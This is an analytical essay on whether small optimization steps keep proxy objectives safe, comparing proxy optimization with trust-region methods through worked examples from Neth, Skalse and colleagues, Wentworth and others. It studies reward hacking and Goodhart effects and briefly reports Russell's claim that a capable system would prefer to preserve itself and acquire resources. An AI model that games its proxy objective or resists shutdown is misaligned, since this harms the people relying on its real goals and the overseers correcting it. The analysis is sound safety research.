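# Local Validity of Proxy Objectives and the Trust-Region Analogy for Small Optimization Steps

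## Proxies, omitted terms and the claim about small steps

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimize in place of a goal that is harder to write down or measure. Schools work to raise test scores because nobody can measure education directly, and governments try to raise gross domestic product as a stand-in for welfare. A proxy leaves things out, but it often works for a while because, in the conditions in which someone chose it, raising the proxy tends to advance the real goal too. How far that agreement extends matters in AI safety because developers train AI systems on objectives they know are incomplete. One hopeful view is that optimizing in small steps does little damage to whatever the objective leaves out. Trust-region methods, a family of algorithms from numerical mathematics, seem to support that view.

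In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that measures research success by counting publications. At first, pushing for more papers improves the research. But the members have limited time, and they soon stop caring how significant or original their papers are and publish many variations of the same one. The number of publications keeps rising while research success falls.

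In the example, the true objective, U, is research success in full, including whatever nobody has written down. The proxy, P, is the number of papers. An omitted term, W, is a part of U that P does not include, such as the significance of the average paper. The general pattern, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law. In one variety, extremal Goodhart, a proxy fails when optimization reaches states unlike those in which people saw it work.

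Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it also raises the true objective, U, in some neighbourhood of the starting state. A sensible designer can hope for local validity, but nothing guarantees it. Neth points out that U may start to fall as soon as optimization begins.

Omitting a term from a proxy is not always harmful. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic sometimes does. It gives one point for the attic alone and none for the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values at one and two. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true objective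 "hackable" if at least one such reversal exists. Once they allow plans that mix actions at random in any proportion, every pair is hackable, apart from trivial cases where the two objectives agree on every ranking or one of them is constant. They define hackability without assuming anything about the path an optimizer takes, and they leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization, which is the question the claim about small steps is meant to answer.

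### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Calling a step small requires a way to measure distance. For a department, one can count papers. For an AI system, what changes is usually a policy, which Skalse and colleagues define as a function that gives a probability distribution over actions in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. The base policy is the policy before optimization, whose behaviour made the proxy look good in the first place.

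The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Suppose that a researcher who finishes a project either writes one full paper or splits the material into two thin ones, and that under the base policy each happens half the time. After a year of counting papers, the researcher splits 60% of the time. For each action one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weights it by the new probability, and adds up:

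KL(new ‖ base) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 nats

A nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the researcher's behaviour had not changed, the divergence would be zero. At 70% splitting it is about 0.082 nats, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence. For a researcher who always splits, the divergence from the base policy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Divergence is not strictly a distance, since exchanging the two policies generally gives a different number. The calculation uses only probabilities, so the move from 50% to 60% would still measure 0.020 nats if the second action were forging the data instead of splitting the paper.

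### Russell's remark

The best-known warning about omitted terms comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion at Edge.org, he considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

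The usual reason is that the omitted and measured variables draw on the same limited resource. Time that a researcher spends checking a result is time not spent on the next paper, so a department that counts only papers has no motive to keep any hours for checking. Careful work then disappears even though the objective doesn't penalize it. Changing a variable that uses none of that resource and affects nothing else would not improve the objective, which may be why Russell wrote "often".

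In the version that the research group AI Impacts reprints, Russell makes this remark after saying that a machine's objective may not match human values and that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources. So his concern was with optimizers strong enough to reach the extremes.

Russell does not think a longer list of goals solves the problem. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he said that an objective with a thousand terms probably lacks another million. His example was the colour of the sky. No list of human priorities mentions it, because nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would object if it turned orange with pink stripes.

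Pinker replied that engineers never build for a single goal (a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine) and that they would test a system thoroughly before giving it control over anything. Russell answered that several goals still combine into one ranking of possible futures, which can be wrong. He added that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in the arithmetic circuitry. Pinker has a serious point about engineering practice, but his defence does not depend on the size of the steps a system takes.

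### The reply from small steps

Russell's remark describes where optimization ends up. One can accept it and still think the steps along the way matter more, because in ordinary life hardly anyone optimizes all the way. A department that publishes ten papers a year goes to eleven, then twelve, rather than straight to thirty. Somebody notices that the work has become thin, and the head of department changes the rules. People and institutions move a little at a time and correct themselves, and the things they forgot to mention should change little over any one small move.

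Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) contains parts of this reply, but does not combine them into an argument about step size. Grace discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that human value is fragile, so that a machine whose goals leave out boredom might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. She answers that this shows only what happens when someone sets a whole component of value to zero. The example reveals little about smaller errors, which seem to her more likely in systems that learn from a lot of data. An image model trained on photographs, for instance, almost never leaves the nose off a face, as a child drawing from memory might.

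That is a fair point about learned objectives, but it offers little reassurance about omitted terms. An omitted term is a component with zero weight, which is the case Grace sets aside. The small perturbations in her argument are errors in the objective. The small-steps reply instead requires the state or policy to move only a small distance, and the error in the objective can be any size.

Two of Grace's other arguments come closer. The first is that a system can make an outcome more likely in a wide range of circumstances without maximizing anything or searching for strange new ways to reach that outcome. Such a system would seldom reach Russell's extremes. The second reruns the standard case for catastrophic AI risk with the word "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations seek power and pursue goals that clearly differ from human goals, yet the trouble they cause stays under control,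 "for some definition of 'under control'". Grace allows that there may be good reasons for the difference, for instance that corporations consist of humans or are not smart enough, but she objects that people making the argument about AI then have to state those reasons. The corporate case is evidence that imperfect goals and tolerable outcomes can coexist, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to small steps and how much to courts, competitors and the consciences of employees.

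The closest published form of the whole reply is a procedure that Neth calls "chill optimization". The optimizer pursues the best available proxy and, if the true objective U starts to fall, stops, looks for a better proxy and begins again. This requires knowing only whether U is rising or falling, not measuring it. Neth finds the idea plausible for public policy and for AI, but he thinks even the direction of change is hard to know, since the effects of optimization may be delayed and other events may raise or lower U at the same time.

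That procedure works mostly because of correction. Small steps help mainly by limiting how much goes wrong before someone notices, so they lose that advantage if nobody can notice. The informal reply doesn't separate small steps from correction, which makes it easy to credit small steps with what correction achieved.

Trust-region methods look like a formal version of the reply because they replace a complicated function with a simple model that matches it at one point, and use the model only within a limited distance of that point. After each trial step, the algorithm compares the actual gain with the predicted gain, then accepts or rejects the step and adjusts the permitted distance.

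### Three claims about a small step

Someone who says that small steps are safe may have any of three claims in mind.

- Claim A: a small step barely changes the omitted terms.
- Claim B: a small step that raises the proxy also raises the true objective.
- Claim C: the harm from a small step stays below a bound that one knows beforehand.

Claim B restates local validity. Claim A is about W alone, and the word "barely" needs a standard of comparison. Almost any smoothly varying quantity will change little over a short enough step, but the proxy will also gain little. It is more informative to compare the change in W with the proxy's gain from the same step.

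A small piece of arithmetic shows how B can hold while A fails. Suppose that the department publishes 10 papers a year with an average significance of 10 points, and that research success is the product of the two, so that U = 100. Time is limited, and each additional paper lowers the average significance by half a point. With h additional papers, research success becomes

U = (10 + h)(10 − h/2) = 100 + 10h − 5h − h²/2

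The term 10h is the gain from publishing more, −5h is the loss from making the original ten papers less significant, and h²/2 is a correction that hardly matters when h is small. One extra paper raises U from 100 to 104.5, so claim B holds, but the drop in significance from 10 to 9.5 cancels about half of the gain from that paper.

Making the step smaller does not change that proportion. At a tenth of a paper (one extra paper every ten years), the gain is 1 point and the loss is still about half of that. A step of one full paper lowers average significance by only half a point out of ten, but after five such steps the department publishes 15 papers with an average significance of 7.5, a quarter lower than at the start, although every step raised U.

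Whether this counts as a failure depends on what people wanted. If research success is the product, the trade was good, and a designer who cares only about U has no complaint so far. Neth similarly allows that a department may do better overall by accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. But someone who wanted significance left alone, or who does not trust anyone's estimate of how much quality to give up for quantity, needed claim A to hold, and it did not.

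Claim B also fails for the same department beyond 15 papers. Going from 16 papers to 17 lowers average significance from 7 to 6.5 and U from 112 to 110.5. Adding a tenth of a paper to 16 lowers average significance by just 0.05, but U still falls. A small absolute change in the omitted term therefore doesn't guarantee that U rises, because the gain from the proxy may be even smaller.

Claim C can hold even where claim B fails. Suppose the head of department knows that an extra paper never lowers the significance of each of the others by more than half a point. Going from 16 papers to 17 can then reduce research success by at most 16 × 0.5 = 8 points, even if the extra paper contributes nothing. The actual loss is 1.5 points, so the bound is loose, but the head can calculate it before anyone writes the paper. Without the half-point limit, the head could not calculate a bound just from knowing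 that the step was one paper long.

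## How a trust-region method works and what its guarantee requires

Suppose someone wants to maximize a function U that takes hours to compute at each point. They know the value and slope of U at the current point, called the centre, and can use these to build a simple model, such as a straight line or a parabola, that is quick to maximize. The model is accurate close to the centre but may be badly wrong further away, so a trust-region method limits each step and checks the result against U.

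The idea grew out of curve fitting. Kenneth Levenberg in 1944 and Donald Marquardt in 1963 added a damping term to a standard method for least-squares problems, which could otherwise take steps that were far too long. Yuan (2000), in *A review of trust region algorithms for optimization*, points out that a damped step also solves the undamped problem with a cap on step length, so one can regard the Levenberg–Marquardt method as an early trust-region method. Michael Powell pioneered explicit caps around 1970 and published a general convergence theorem in 1975. The name "trust region" came later, with John Dennis in 1978 and Danny Sorensen's work on Newton's method in 1982.

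### One iteration

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, set out the classical algorithm for minimizing a function. With the signs reversed for maximization, one iteration goes like this:

1. Build a model m of U at the centre x. The usual choice is a quadratic with the slope and approximate curvature of U at x.
2. Find the step s that maximizes m(x + s) among all steps no longer than the current radius.
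3. Measure U at the trial point x + s.
4. Divide the actual gain by the predicted gain: r = [U(x + s) − U(x)] / [m(x + s) − m(x)].
5. If U has risen, accept the step and make x + s the new centre. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Adjust the radius. Typical thresholds for r are 0.10 and 0.75. Below 0.10 the radius shrinks, above 0.75 it grows (up to a ceiling), and in between it stays about the same.

Steps 4 to 6 make up the ratio test. A ratio well above 1 means the model was wrong, because U rose by more than predicted. The radius still grows, because the test is meant to find improvement in U, and underestimating the increase doesn't prevent that.

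Take U(x) = x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1 with a value of 0.5. At the centre 0, U has the value 0 and the slope 1, so the matching linear model is m(x) = x. This model rises forever, and its highest point within any radius is at the right-hand edge. Start with a radius of 4 and halve it after each failure:

| Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −4 | −1 | Reject, halve the radius |
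| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept, keep the radius |

The new centre is x = 1, where the slope of U is zero, so the new linear model is flat and the method stops. It landed exactly on the peak only because the example uses round numbers, but the pattern in the ratios is general. A step of length h from 0 has the ratio 1 − h/2, which approaches 1 as h shrinks, so a method that keeps halving its radius must eventually find a step that works.

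### What the guarantee requires

Powell's theorem, as Alexandrov and colleagues present it, covers any starting point. It assumes that U has an upper limit, that its slope changes continuously, and that the curvature of the models stays within a fixed bound. Each step must also achieve, on the model, at least a fixed fraction of the gain from a move straight uphill. Under these conditions, the slope of U at the successive centres comes arbitrarily close to zero. The slope converges to zero if the method accepts a step only when the ratio exceeds some small positive number, rather than whenever U rises.

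A point with zero slope is called stationary. It need not be a peak, let alone the highest one. A mountain pass, for example, is level but has higher ground on either side. In an example from UW-Madison's *Lecture 24 trust region* (2025), a method that follows only the slope stays at such a point, while a trust-region method whose model includes curvature moves away from it by the full radius. But no version of the theorem guarantees that the method will reach the global maximum.

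The main demand on the model is first-order agreement. At every centre the model must have the same value and the same slope as U:

m(x) = U(x) and ∇m(x) = ∇U(x)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, which gives the slope in every direction. The condition applies only at the centre, since the radius can always shrink until agreement there is sufficient.

Conn, Scheinberg and Vicente (2006), in *Global Convergence of General Derivative-Free Trust-Region Algorithms*, make this argument precise for functions whose slope nobody can calculate. The optimizer then has to build its model from values of U at sample points, and the slopes will not match exactly. They call a model "fully linear" within a radius Δ if, everywhere in that region,

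slope error ≤ κ₁Δ and value error ≤ κ₂Δ²

The constants κ₁ and κ₂ must stay the same for every radius, so when the radius halves, the largest permitted error in the slope also halves, and the largest permitted error in the value falls to a quarter.

The proof that short steps succeed then takes a few lines. Write g for the model's slope at the centre and c for the fixed fraction that each step must achieve. Once the radius is small, the predicted gain is at least (c/2)‖g‖Δ, where ‖g‖ is the size of g. The model's value may be wrong by κ₂Δ² at the centre and by the same amount at the trial point, so the predicted and actual gains differ by at most 2κ₂Δ². Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

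|r − 1| ≤ 4κ₂Δ / (c‖g‖)

The error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so a small enough radius brings the ratio close to 1 as long as g is not zero.

In the worked example, the value error is x²/2, so κ₂ is ½, and c and g are both 1. With these values, the bound guarantees a ratio of at least 0.10 for any radius up to 0.45. The actual ratio at 0.45 is 0.775, so the bound is conservative.

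If a step fails and the model isn't fully linear, Conn and colleagues' algorithm keeps the radius, collects more values of U and improves the model. It shrinks the radius only if the ratio is poor even though the model is fully linear. A model slope near zero may mean that the optimizer has reached a stationary point or merely that the model is inaccurate, so before relying on a nearly flat model, the algorithm improves it within a radius that shrinks along with the slope.

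Another way to relax first-order agreement is to allow an error in proportion to the slope. Carter (1989), in *Numerical optimization in Hilbert space using inexact function and gradient evaluations*, proved convergence for trust-region methods that know neither the values nor the slopes of the function exactly. Gratton and Toint (2018), in *A note on solving nonlinear optimization problems*, give a simple form of the condition on the slope:

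‖g − ∇U(x)‖ ≤ ω‖g‖

where ω has to be suitably small. With a single variable it is easy to see what this rules out. If the model's slope is 1 and ω is 0.8, the true slope lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1.8. It may be far from 1, but a short step to the right still raises U. If ω were 1.2, the true slope could be −0.2, and the same step would lower U however short it was.

With several variables, the direction of the error matters as well as its size. In Carter's theory, an error at right angles to the model's slope satisfies the condition automatically, because it doesn't change how fast U rises in the direction of that slope.

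### An omitted term that has a slope

One can read the worked example as proxy optimization, with x as the proxy P and −x²/2 as the omitted term W. W has zero slope at the centre 0, so P and U agree to first order there, and a short step that raises P also raises U.

If the proxy is still x but the omitted term is −1.5x, then U = x − 1.5x = −0.5x. A step of length h raises the proxy by h and lowers U by h/2. The ratio is −0.5 whether the radius is 4 or 0.001, so the trust-region method rejects every step and shrinks the radius towards zero without finding one that works.

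Both relaxed conditions fail here. The error in the slope is 1.5 at every radius, so for any κ₁ it exceeds κ₁Δ once the radius Δ is small enough. The proxy's own slope is 1, so the error also exceeds ω times that slope for any ω below 1.

The optimizer lost only time because it rejected the steps, not because the steps were short. Taking the same steps without measuring U would lose half a point of U for every point of proxy gained, and a thousand steps of 0.001 would do the same damage as one step of 1.

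The method gives two guarantees. The first is that it never moves to a centre where U is lower. This requires only that it measure U correctly and be able to go back, so it holds even if the model is random. The second is that it makes progress until it reaches a stationary point, which requires the model to be accurate near each centre. On a computer, trying a point and going back has no lasting effect, because the point is only a set of numbers. A university department, however, can't find out what a new publication target does to its research without adopting it for a while, and it may not be able to undo all of the effects.

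Even with perfect measurements, the ratio test does not protect omitted terms as such. If U = P + W and the proxy serves as the model, the ratio becomes

r = (ΔP + ΔW) / ΔP = 1 + ΔW/ΔP

where Δ now stands for the change over the step. With an omitted term of −0.8x the ratio is 0.2 at every radius, and the method accepts every step although the omitted term loses 80% of what the proxy gains. In terms of the three claims about small steps, the test enforces claim B, that U rises. It has no bearing on claim A, that the omitted terms barely change, because it looks only at the total.

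A proxy that agrees with U to first order at the start can lose that agreement after one accepted step. In the example U(x) = x − x²/2, the accepted step moves the centre to x = 1. A trust-region method builds a new model there, which is flat, but the proxy is still x, with a slope of 1. Under the proxy, a step of length h to the right should gain h. The step actually changes U by −h²/2, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is −h/2 and every step to the right fails. The guarantee requires first-order agreement at every centre, which a proxy chosen once at the start can't be expected to provide.

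### How engineers make a wrong model usable

Aircraft designers regularly work with models that are wrong in this way. An accurate simulation of the air around a wing is slow, so they want to do most of the optimization on a faster, less accurate one. Alexandrov warns in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* that a design that scores better on the faster model may not score better on the accurate one.

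The optimizer can avoid this problem by correcting the approximate model at each centre. In *Managing Models in Simulation-Based Design*, Alexandrov (2005) sees no reason to assume that an approximate model follows the trends of an accurate one, and so requires the two to match in value and slope at the centre (first-order agreement). One way to do this is to subtract the approximate model from the accurate one, find the value and slope of the difference at the centre, and add the straight line they define to the approximate model. If the approximate model is x and the accurate one is −0.5x, the difference is −1.5x and the corrected model is −0.5x, so the optimizer now steps to the left and U rises.

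That difference, U − P, is the term the proxy omits. The engineers measure its value and slope at each new point they move to.

A second correction multiplies the fast model instead of adding to it. The multiplier is a straight line that matches the ratio β(x) = U(x)/P(x) at the centre. *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization* (Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues, 2000) tried this on a wing section with a flap, at close to the speed of sound. The goal was to minimize drag by adjusting the section's angle to the oncoming air and the flap's vertical position. The accurate simulation included the viscosity of air and took about 21 minutes per run, while the fast one ignored viscosity and took about 23 seconds.

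Alexandrov and colleagues chose the problem as a potential worst case, and it was one. The two simulations showed opposite trends, so a designer who followed the faster, less accurate one would have moved in the wrong direction. Correcting its value and slope at the starting point reversed its trend, and the method found the solution at the next iteration. Drag fell by about 13%. Ordinary optimization on the accurate simulation took 14 runs and 13 slope calculations, or about 12 hours. Using the corrected faster model reduced this to three runs and three slope calculations on the accurate simulation, and the whole process took about two and a half hours.

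The method worked impressively well with a bad model, but it needed the accurate simulation to do so. The same paper notes that the correction can make "any two unrelated functions" match to first order. Even a formula that had nothing to do with drag would have satisfied the conditions for convergence once corrected. But it would have been useful only very close to each centre, so the designers would have had to rerun the accurate simulation after almost every step.

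The quality of the approximate model therefore affects how much computation the search needs more than which solution it reaches. Alexandrov reports that the method typically cuts the number of accurate evaluations by a factor of three to seven. In one problem with 84 variables, the computing time fell from about 35 hours to about 7. These reductions depend on the corrected model staying useful some distance from the centre of the trust region. Alexandrov describes this as a hope that has held so far in simulations of fluid flow.

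Between two accurate measurements, the optimizer may take many steps on the corrected model, say from A to B and then to C. The step from A to B goes uphill on U, but the straight line from A to C may start downhill. If the trial point C fails, moving back along that line towards A may never reach a point better than A. A trust-region method instead optimizes the model again within a smaller region around A, which can change the step's direction as well as its length.

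Before engineers adopted trust regions, many of them limited how far a design could move in one step, setting these "move limits" by intuition. The 1998 framework paper acknowledges that move limits can work well in practice, but its authors knew of no convergence proof for algorithms that use them. A trust radius serves a similar purpose, but the algorithm adjusts it by systematically comparing the approximation with the true function, which makes a proof possible.

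### The algorithm and proxy optimization side by side

Small steps on a fixed proxy resemble move limits more than trust regions. Some algorithms for training AI systems, such as trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), restrict how far a policy moves in one update, but limiting distance is only one part of the trust-region method. The method also uses a ratio test, which requires measurements of the true objective that people who rely on a proxy often cannot get.

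The guarantee applies to U only if the test measures actual changes in U, not in the proxy P. In the example with U = −0.5x and P = x, testing against P would make the predicted and actual gains identical, so the ratio would be 1 at every radius. The algorithm would be working correctly, but it would accept every step and keep lengthening the steps up to its ceiling while U fell.

The table compares the parts of the algorithm with what someone who optimizes a proxy usually has.

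| Part of the trust-region method | Counterpart in proxy optimization |
|---|---|
| True function, measured at the centre and at every trial point | The true objective U, often impossible to measure in full, or measurable only late or with noise |
| Model built at the centre | The proxy P, usually chosen in advance and not fitted to U at the current state |
| First-order agreement, or a bounded error in the slope | None by default. Local validity requires only that U rises when P does, and nobody may have checked it |
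| Correction of the model's value and slope | Measuring what the proxy omits and revising the proxy to include it |
| Radius | A cap on the size of a change, such as the limits on policy updates in TRPO and PPO |
| Ratio test | None, unless someone measures U after the step. Testing against P checks the wrong function |
| Rejection of a failed step | Undoing the change, if somebody notices the harm and it is reversible |
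| Adjustment of the radius | A cap set by intuition or by results on the proxy, like a move limit |
| New model at each new centre | Usually the same proxy as before |
| Convergence to a stationary point of U | None. At best, convergence to a stationary point of P |

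## What one short step does to an omitted term

Without a ratio test, only short steps protect what a proxy omits. Basic calculus shows how much they protect it.

### The change to first order

*Constructing Goodhart*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, uses an old story about Soviet nail factories. Officials judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. A manager can make more nails by adding machines, which doesn't change the size of each nail, or by using a smaller mould, which makes each nail smaller.

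Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Let the proxy P be the value that comes from the number of nails, and the omitted term W the value that comes from their size, with U = P + W. One unit of extra machinery adds 1 point to P and nothing to W. One unit of mould shrinkage adds 2 points to P and takes 3 points from W. With machinery listed first, the gradients are

∇P = (1, 2) and ∇W = (0, −3)

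The fastest way to raise P is to move along ∇P, which means two units of shrinkage for every unit of machinery. For a step of length Δ in that direction,

change in P = Δ·|∇P| + a remainder of order Δ²

change in W = Δ·|∇W|·cos θ + a remainder of order Δ²

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the factory, |∇P| is about 2.24, |∇W| is 3 and cos θ is about −0.89. A step of 0.1 therefore adds 0.224 points to P and takes 0.268 from W, so U falls by 0.045. A step of 0.01 makes each of these numbers ten times smaller. The factory still loses 1.2 points of W for every point of P it gains, because that ratio is |∇W|·cos θ / |∇P|, which doesn't contain Δ.

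Adding the two changes gives the condition for a short step to raise U:

|∇P| + |∇W|·cos θ > 0

An omitted term with a gentler slope than the proxy cannot break this condition, whatever direction it points. A steeper one breaks it if it points far enough against the proxy. The condition is equivalent to the angle φ between ∇P and ∇U being less than 90°. In the factory, ∇U is (1, −1) and φ is about 108°, so U falls.

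A shorter step does make these formulas more accurate, but in the factory that only makes it more certain that U will fall.

### Repeating the step

Suppose the optimizer covers a total distance L in n equal steps and recalculates the gradient of the same proxy after each one. Each step changes W by (L/n)·|∇W|·cos θ, plus a remainder of order (L/n)². The sum of the n first-order terms hardly depends on n, while the sum of the remainders is of order L²/n and approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

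As the steps shrink toward zero, the optimizer's path approaches a single curve that follows the gradient of P at every point. The total change in W is whatever W gains or loses along that curve. W has no influence on the path, so dividing the path into smaller steps does not improve W. This assumes that nobody stops the optimization or changes the proxy along the way.

### Three starting points

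The slopes and angles at the starting point determine what a short step does. A comment under Wentworth's essay gives an example. Someone wants to maximize x + y on the circle x² + y² = 2, but y is hard to measure, so they use x as a proxy. The best point is (1, 1), where the sum is 2. Maximizing x leads to (√2, 0), where the sum is about 1.41. In reply, Wentworth suggested also allowing points inside the circle, and this version contains all three starting points that matter.

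The first has slack, meaning that resources are left over. From the point (0.2, 0.3), well inside the circle, a step of 0.1 raises x to 0.3 and leaves y unchanged, so the sum rises by 0.1. In the nail factory, the omitted term can even improve. A factory with a randomly chosen mould may be making giant nails that nobody can use, and a smaller mould would then improve both the number and the size. But slack only means that nothing forces a trade-off, so an omitted term may still fall as the proxy rises, as −1.5x did in the trust-region example. An efficient optimizer would also use up the slack.

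The second starting point is a Pareto optimum, a state in which no quantity can rise unless another falls. Every point on the circle with x and y both positive is a Pareto optimum. From there, x can rise only by moving along the circle, where the slopes of x and y have opposite signs (cos θ = −1). A small increase in x lowers y by x/y times as much. At (0.5, 1.32) this ratio is 0.38, so the sum U rises. At (1.2, 0.75) it is 1.6, so U falls. In this example, raising x from a Pareto optimum always lowers y, but U can rise or fall.

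At the true optimum, (1, 1), y falls at a rate of exactly one unit for each unit of x gained. The same one-for-one tradeoff between P and W holds at any smooth optimum. If no permitted direction raises U, then W must lose whatever P gains, to first order, so only the remainder can change U. The table shows what happens as the optimizer turns away from (1, 1) in steps of 0.1 radian, about six degrees.

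| Total turn (radians) | x, the proxy | y, the omitted term | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.1 | 1.095 | 0.895 | 1.990 |
| 0.2 | 1.179 | 0.781 | 1.960 |
| 0.3 | 1.251 | 0.660 | 1.911 |
| 0.4 | 1.310 | 0.532 | 1.842 |
| 0.5 | 1.357 | 0.398 | 1.755 |

The first turn lowers y, the omitted term, by 10.5% but the sum by only 0.5%, so someone watching the sum would hardly notice the loss. The relative difference is larger for a turn of 0.01 radian, which lowers y by 1% and the sum by 0.005%.

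This is the only one of the three starting points where a shorter step reduces the harm to U relative to the proxy's gain. The harm grows with the square of the turn, so halving a turn quarters the loss in the sum but only about halves the gain in x. The advantage doesn't last, because after one turn the state is no longer the optimum. The fifth turn lowers the sum by 0.087, almost nine times as much as the first. Anybody who knew they were at the true optimum would also have no reason to push the proxy.

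### Whether real systems start near a Pareto optimum

Wentworth expects most real systems to start at or near a Pareto optimum. A nail factory, for example, tracks indicators such as the number, size and strength of its nails. Everybody agrees to changes that improve one indicator without worsening the others, so those changes soon run out. The sales and quality assurance departments then argue over number versus size and settle on a compromise that is probably not the best one. Any further push for more nails has to make something else worse. Wentworth allows that this may still help overall at first, for instance if the factory has a culture of needless perfectionism, but says that continued pushing will take the factory past the best point.

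The argument is plausible for things people already track but weaker for omitted terms. Free improvements disappear because somebody notices them, and nobody looks for them in a quantity that no one measures. A factory can be at a Pareto optimum for its three indicators and still have an easy way to make less noise. Pushing for more nails might then increase or reduce the noise. Another comment under the essay makes a related point about calling an ordinary machine-learning system Pareto optimal, which means little until one says which objectives the term covers.

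Wentworth also overstates one step when he writes that optimizing a proxy from a Pareto optimum will definitely harm all the other objectives. By his own definition, it has to harm at least one of them, but not necessarily all. For example, the factory might make its nails smaller and stronger at the same time.

The essay offers no data, and examples from business are mixed. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of incentive theory, cites a study of a firm that installs car windshields. Output rose when the firm switched from salaries to piece rates, partly because the new pay encouraged hard work and partly because it attracted workers who did well under it. So the firm had slack, at least from its owners' point of view. The workers may have seen the loss of an easier pace as a harm, which again raises the question of whose objectives count. Sears, by contrast,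 paid its car mechanics according to repair profits, and they misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. The company dropped the scheme in 1992. Gibbons regards the windshield firm as an exception, because few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor.

Simulations give some idea of what happens when the start does have slack. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built many small artificial environments, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. In each they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and used blends of the two as proxies. They then optimized the proxies with increasing pressure, starting from a policy that acts at random. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Real proxies and true rewards are not random draws, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real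 proxies fail. But it fits Wentworth's expectation that trouble from a random start is usually not immediate.

They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a policy's reward is a linear function on that solid. A random policy lies inside. From there the steepest path up the proxy is a straight line, and the true reward rises along it as long as φ, the angle between the two rewards, is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

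The sum x + y may also keep rising after the optimizer reaches the circle. In his reply to the comment about the circle, Wentworth wrote that the proxy x starts to fail at the boundary, but whether it does depends on where the optimizer reaches it. An optimizer that starts at (0, 1.2) and moves right meets the circle at about (0.75, 1.2), where the sum is 1.95. It then slides along the circle to (1, 1), where the sum reaches 2, and the sum falls only if it continues past that point.

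### Steepest steps and other improving steps

So far the optimizer has always taken the steepest step. A manager who wants more nails could instead add only machines. P would rise less for a step of the same length, but U would rise by 1 point per unit instead of falling. With some other numbers, the steepest step would be safer. A proxy's safety therefore depends partly on how the optimizer chooses among the steps that improve the proxy.

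The theorem on hackable proxies by Skalse and colleagues applies to every improving step. Except in trivial cases, a proxy reverses the true objective's ranking of at least one pair of policies. This holds for the set of all randomized policies and for any set that contains an open set, a region in which every policy has some room around it in all directions.

The result holds however small the region is. Both rewards are linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so each has the same slope everywhere. Unless the two slopes point the same way, some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Shrinking the region shortens the steps but leaves all the directions available. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also holds among policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic.

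This limits what local validity can mean. If it means that every small step that raises P also raises U, then within the theorem's setting (finite environments and policies that may randomize), only a proxy that ranks policies just as U does is locally valid. Such a proxy omits nothing that affects the ranking. If local validity refers only to the step a particular optimizer takes, the theorem doesn't rule it out, because a path of steepest ascent is a line, and a line contains no open set when policies can vary in more than one way. The theorem also doesn't cover finite sets of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that useful pairs without any reversal always exist.

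The effect of a step on U depends on both φ and how the optimizer chooses the step. If it picks a direction at random from all those that raise P, the chance that the step lowers U is φ/180°. This holds in any number of dimensions, because only the part of the step in the plane of the two gradients affects P or U. At an angle of 18°, one in ten of these random steps lowers U. The steepest step for P at the same angle always raises U, as long as it is short and meets no boundary, and it achieves 95% of the largest possible gain in U for its length. At 80°, four in nine of the random steps lower U, while the steepest step still raises it.

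Researchers disagree about which path real optimizers take. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms that optimize policies to follow roughly the steepest path. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path, because they consider optimization in deep reinforcement learning poorly understood and its results often erratic. The steepest-path assumption seems even weaker for institutions. A researcher under pressure to publish will probably choose the change that is easiest for them, which may not be the one that raises their publication count fastest.

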